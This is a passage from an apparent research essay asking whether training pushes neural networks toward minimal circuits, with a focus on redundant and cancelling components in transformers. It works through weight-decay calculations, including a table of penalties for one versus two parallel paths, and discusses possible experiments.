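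But a tolerance for error weakens the first step too, because the smallest circuit for a given error need not be the smallest for a slightly larger one. In Jacot's framework, the number of gates needed to approximate a function to within an error ε grows like ε^(−γ). Jacot estimates γ at about 18 for language models, from how slowly their test error falls with more data. If that estimate is right, letting the error rise by 1% permits a circuit with 1.01^(−18), or about 0.84, times as many gates. Even a minimal circuit could then shrink by about 16%, though perhaps only by rewiring it. A smaller network therefore has to match the original's loss, not just come close, to show that the original wasn't minimal.

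Partial repair makes the second step harder to establish. Suppose that when head A is removed, head B restores 70% of A's contribution and the other 30% is lost. A is not removable, because nothing else supplies that 30%. B is removable only if the model does equally well without it while A is working, and the 70% figure doesn't measure that. On the two-name task in GPT-2 small, removing either the name movers or the backups lowers the logit difference, so neither group is entirely removable by this standard.

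The two groups of heads still overlap in function, since removing both does far more damage than the separate losses would suggest. Doing the shared work only once would require rewriting the heads, and the resulting circuit might not be smaller if each head uses the same weights for the shared work and for what it alone contributes. Overlap is therefore weaker evidence against minimality than the presence of a part that researchers can simply delete.

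### Cancelling as waste

The by-product view seems to rescue the minimal-circuit claim. If the compensating parts were contributing to the model's output all along, deleting them would change that output, so they aren't removable and the second step is false.

This isn't enough by itself, because a smallest circuit also can't contain a group of parts that fewer parts could replace. In the earlier example, one component adds *x* to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7*x*. Deleting the second would change the total from 0.3*x* to *x*, so it can't be removed. But a single component that adds 0.3*x* could replace both. If that is all the two components do, the circuit is no more minimal than one with an unused spare.

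The replacement fails if the second component also serves other inputs. The copy suppression head in GPT-2 small is a likely example, because it suppresses a repeated word whichever earlier component predicted it. Without it, every component that might predict a repeated word would need its own correction. If there are thirty such components, one shared suppressor is probably smaller than thirty separate corrections, so the cancelling is consistent with a preference for small circuits.

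The dose experiments by Ahmad and colleagues give some evidence that counterweights do more than oppose the core. If a counterweight only copied the core with the opposite sign, it would contribute only γλ, and a weaker core could replace the pair. The fitted lines needed an additional term with separate values for true and false statements, and the researchers interpret the difference between those values as information that the counterweight gets by other routes. Forcing both types of statement to share one value worsened the fit in all four models. In Mistral, the line then predicted the held-out doses worse than a constant would have.

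Many counterweights therefore respond to more than the core, but that doesn't show that their other responses are useful. The Mistral neuron in layer 31, for example, pushes against the right verdict even without a signal from the core, so its other inputs don't help on this task either. If the neuron is useful enough to justify its weights, it must be because it helps on other text.

Opposition to the predicted token may also be very common. Ahmad and colleagues cite Oskin's study of 18 models, in which contributions opposing the predicted token outweigh those supporting it by a median factor of seven. Some of this opposition may not be cancellation, because a component that lowers every logit equally does not change the prediction.

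Patrawala and colleagues call the correction between adjacent layers "puzzling from an efficiency standpoint". When the next layer erases information, only that layer can use it. Erasing might make sense if the information is needed only briefly or if the model needs to make room, but a later layer could do it after several layers had used the information. Corrections are frequent in Llama 3.1 8B, where the researchers counted one whenever the outputs of two adjacent layers had a cosine similarity below −0.1. Out of 31 adjacent pairs, some tokens averaged fewer than 8 corrections and others more than 11.

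The proposed explanation, in which one layer writes candidate features and the next removes the wrong ones, would make the cancelling less wasteful, because the second layer's attention heads can bring in context that the first layer lacked. But a layer with the right context could write only the correct feature, and the first layer would not need to write any candidates. The explanation is therefore consistent with a preference for small circuits only if writing and removing candidates takes fewer operations than writing the correct feature directly, which is possible but untested. Patrawala and colleagues leave open whether the mechanism is efficient. They suggest changing the architecture so that models cancel less. If the loss then fell, that would suggest that the cancelling results from architectural constraints and is not the best available solution.

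### What a second copy costs

A bias towards small circuits removes duplicates only if its measure of size penalises them, and measures differ a lot on this. Suppose a network has two identical heads in one layer, each writing half of what a single head could write.

An exact copy of a head adds as many gates or active weights to a circuit as the original. It can add very little to the description length, though, because a code that can refer back to the original needs only a short instruction to repeat it. A plain list of weights can't refer back, so it must include the copy's weights in full. Real backups are not exact copies, so the description would also have to specify how they differ.

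The second head adds no depth, since it runs alongside the first. *Path-Conditioned Attention Mobility* (2026) describes two versions of a vision transformer, one that ran 120 attention heads in 40 successive steps and another that ran the same 120 heads in 20. The amount of arithmetic was essentially the same, and a matched comparison found no measurable loss of quality. Measured by depth, the second version is half the size of the first, but their gate counts would be nearly the same. Cancelling, unlike a parallel backup, can add depth, because the component that cancels has to run after the one it responds to.

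Jacot's simplified measure, which multiplies each weight's size by the output's sensitivity to it and adds up the results, also does not penalize duplicates. If the weights are single numbers instead of matrices, and a signal of size 1 passes through *L* of them whose product is *c*, each weight contributes *c*, so the path's total is *L* · *c*. Two paths that each carry *c*/2 have the same combined total.

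The same measure does penalise cancelling. If one component multiplies its input by 1 and a second subtracts 0.7 times the result, the output is 0.3 times the input. The first weight contributes 1 × 0.3 and the second 0.7 × 1, for a total of 1.0. A single weight of 0.3 would produce the same output with a total of 0.3. A network that minimised this measure could therefore contain many duplicates but should contain little cancelling of this type.

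### The cost in squared weights

Ordinary training doesn't directly minimise any of these measures. If it includes an explicit penalty on the network, the penalty is usually weight decay. The following calculation illustrates how weight decay applies to duplicates, again using single numbers in place of matrices.

A signal passes through *L* weights in a row, which together multiply it by *c*. For a fixed product, the sum of the squares is lowest when all the weights have the same size, c^(1/L). The path therefore costs at least

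L · c^(2/L)

Now replace it with *n* separate paths that each carry c/n. Each costs at least L · (c/n)^(2/L), and together they cost

n · L · (c/n)^(2/L) = L · c^(2/L) · n^(1 − 2/L)

The exponent of *n* is negative when *L* is 1, zero when *L* is 2, and positive for longer paths. With *c* = 4, the lowest possible costs are:

| Weights in a row (L) | One path | Two separate paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 8 |
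| 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 7.56 | 9.52 |
| 4 | 8 | 11.31 |

So weight decay encourages duplicates in the shortest paths, has no effect on them in paths with two weights, and discourages them in longer paths. The same threshold of 2 appears in the theorem by Varma and colleagues on when training keeps several mechanisms. As *L* grows, the factor n^(1 − 2/L) approaches *n*, so the total penalty for *n* copies approaches *n* times the penalty for one.

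This agrees with more general results. *Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression* (2022) proves that weight decay on parallel subnetworks of depth *L* is equivalent to penalizing the subnetworks' strengths, each raised to the power 2/*L*. *From deep to Shallow* (2020) derives a similar penalty and notes that as the network gets deeper, the penalty approaches "best-subset regression", which selects a limited set of inputs.

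*Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) shows that even with two layers, weight decay favours solutions with few active neurons. This is compatible with the second row of the table, because weight decay can favour one useful neuron over several less useful ones and still penalise one neuron and two copies at half strength equally. The preference for low rank that *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) describes in deep networks doesn't discourage copies that write in the same direction either, because they add no rank.

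An attention head contains two products of this type. Its value and output weights multiply to determine what it copies, and its query and key weights multiply to determine where it attends. In a made-up example where both products must equal 4, one head has a weight-decay penalty of 8 + 8 = 16. Two heads can split the copying product between them, which keeps that part of the penalty at 8 in total. They can't split the query–key product, because each head has its own softmax and needs the full product to put most of its attention on "Mary". The penalty for two heads is therefore 8 + 16 = 24. Duplicating the head raises the weight-decay penalty by 50% in this example, whereas it would double a count of active weights.

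The calculation assumes that the copies stay separate throughout. *generalization and infinite width*, a post by Dmitry Vaintrob, describes a way of "cloning" a network that combines them. Every neuron in the middle layers is duplicated, and each copy takes input from both copies in the layer before at half strength. One connection of weight *w* becomes four of weight *w*/2, and 4 · (w/2)² equals w². With suitable scaling at the two ends, the larger network behaves the same and has the same sum of squared weights. In the table's third row, the sum for two copies would stay at 7.56.

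Transformers are closer to the cloned arrangement than to separate paths, because every later component reads the sum of what earlier heads have written to the residual stream. The penalty on long separate paths may therefore rarely apply to transformers, but the extra query and key weights still count against redundancy.

However, the post also notes that a network that performs many tasks has to divide its weight norm among them, so each small circuit may face a much stronger penalty than it would if the network learned only that task. Duplicates could then be penalized more in a language model than in a toy network.

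### Replies in defence of the claim

GPT-2 small has a fixed architecture that runs all 144 heads on every token, so an idle head adds no arithmetic. This is a good defence of the minimal-circuit claim for heads that do nothing, but it is weaker for backup heads, because a backup head needs particular weights to find the right name and copy it, and weight decay penalises those weights.

*Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* argues that simple functions take up more of the parameter space, but this doesn't explain a working backup either. If a second head that copies names were no use on the training text, then in most settings of the weights that fit the text, that head would do something else or nothing. A working backup with no use would therefore be surprising on this view too. The reply also raises a problem for its defenders, because if using a spare head carries no penalty,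 the architecture gives training no reason to use fewer heads.

A second defence is that training may push towards small circuits but stop long before it reaches the smallest. *PathProx* (2022) offers independent support for this. It notes that several theoretical papers prove that sparse solutions to the weight decay objective exist, but that ordinary gradient descent rarely finds them. It proposes a different algorithm that tends to find them.

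This defence gives up the strongest version of the claim and distinguishes the solutions the objective favours from those training finds. It can be tested, because redundancy left over from an unfinished process should shrink as training continues. In the OLMo models, however, cancelling between adjacent layers grows during training despite weight decay. This is a problem for the defence unless the cancelling lowers the loss by enough to outweigh the weight decay penalty.

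Defenders of the preference can also say that apparently spare heads serve other purposes. This is the most plausible reply for the backup name movers, which have some effect even while the name movers are intact. But training text is so varied that one can suppose an unknown use for any head, so the reply should count only when removing the head raises the loss on that text or when someone identifies the use. Even if two heads are both useful, a single head might be able to replace them.

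### How much redundancy each version allows

Critics can object that these replies make the claim impossible to refute. If defenders can always say that idle heads carry no penalty, that training has not yet removed working backups, and that every other head has some unknown use, then the claim is compatible with any amount of redundancy and makes no prediction about it. The objection is fair unless defenders specify how much redundancy would count against the claim, and that amount depends on the version of the claim.

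The claim that training returns the smallest circuit rules out any redundancy. One head that could be removed without raising the loss would refute it, and so would one cancelling pair that a single component could replace without raising the loss. But we learn little from refuting it, because a network could be within 1% of the smallest possible size and still contain some redundancy.

A preference for functions with small circuits, expressed as a prior over functions, allows any amount of redundancy in the network. The clearest demonstration is a theorem in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (Vaintrob and Hänni, 2026) about Bayesian learning in infinitely wide networks of fixed depth, with a particular scaling of the prior. Up to some loss of accuracy, such a network generalises from an amount of data polynomial in the number of inputs on exactly those functions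 that networks of polynomial size can represent. Part of the proof selects a polynomial number of neurons that reproduce what the infinite network has learned. Almost all of the neurons are therefore unnecessary, but the network still has the preference for functions with small circuits.

A prior that favours small circuits can predict either a great deal of redundancy or almost none, depending on how heavily it penalises each gate. Suppose that a circuit has 1,000 signals that an extra gate could read. These form about 500,000 pairs, each of which gives a way to add one useless two-input gate. If every gate halves the weight, these possibilities far outweigh the penalty, and most of the probability goes to circuits with many useless gates. (In a very small circuit, the penalty can still outweigh the number of pairs.) If the penalty is instead 20 bits per gate, which is roughly what it takes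 to specify the two signals a gate reads, the expected number of useless gates of this type is about a half.

Jacot's guarantee is also loose. It allows a million gates where 1,000 would be enough, and those million gates could be a thousand copies of the same circuit.

If training merely tends to favour smaller circuits, redundancy should fall when the pressure towards small circuits rises. Researchers could train the same transformer with several strengths of weight decay, keep only the versions that reach the same loss, and count the working backups in each. The calculation with query and key weights predicts fewer duplicated heads under stronger weight decay. Cancelling should decline too, because two large weights that mostly offset each other incur a larger penalty than one small weight. If neither declined, weight decay would not be giving transformers a preference for small circuits,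 even though it favours efficient ones in small networks that learn modular addition.
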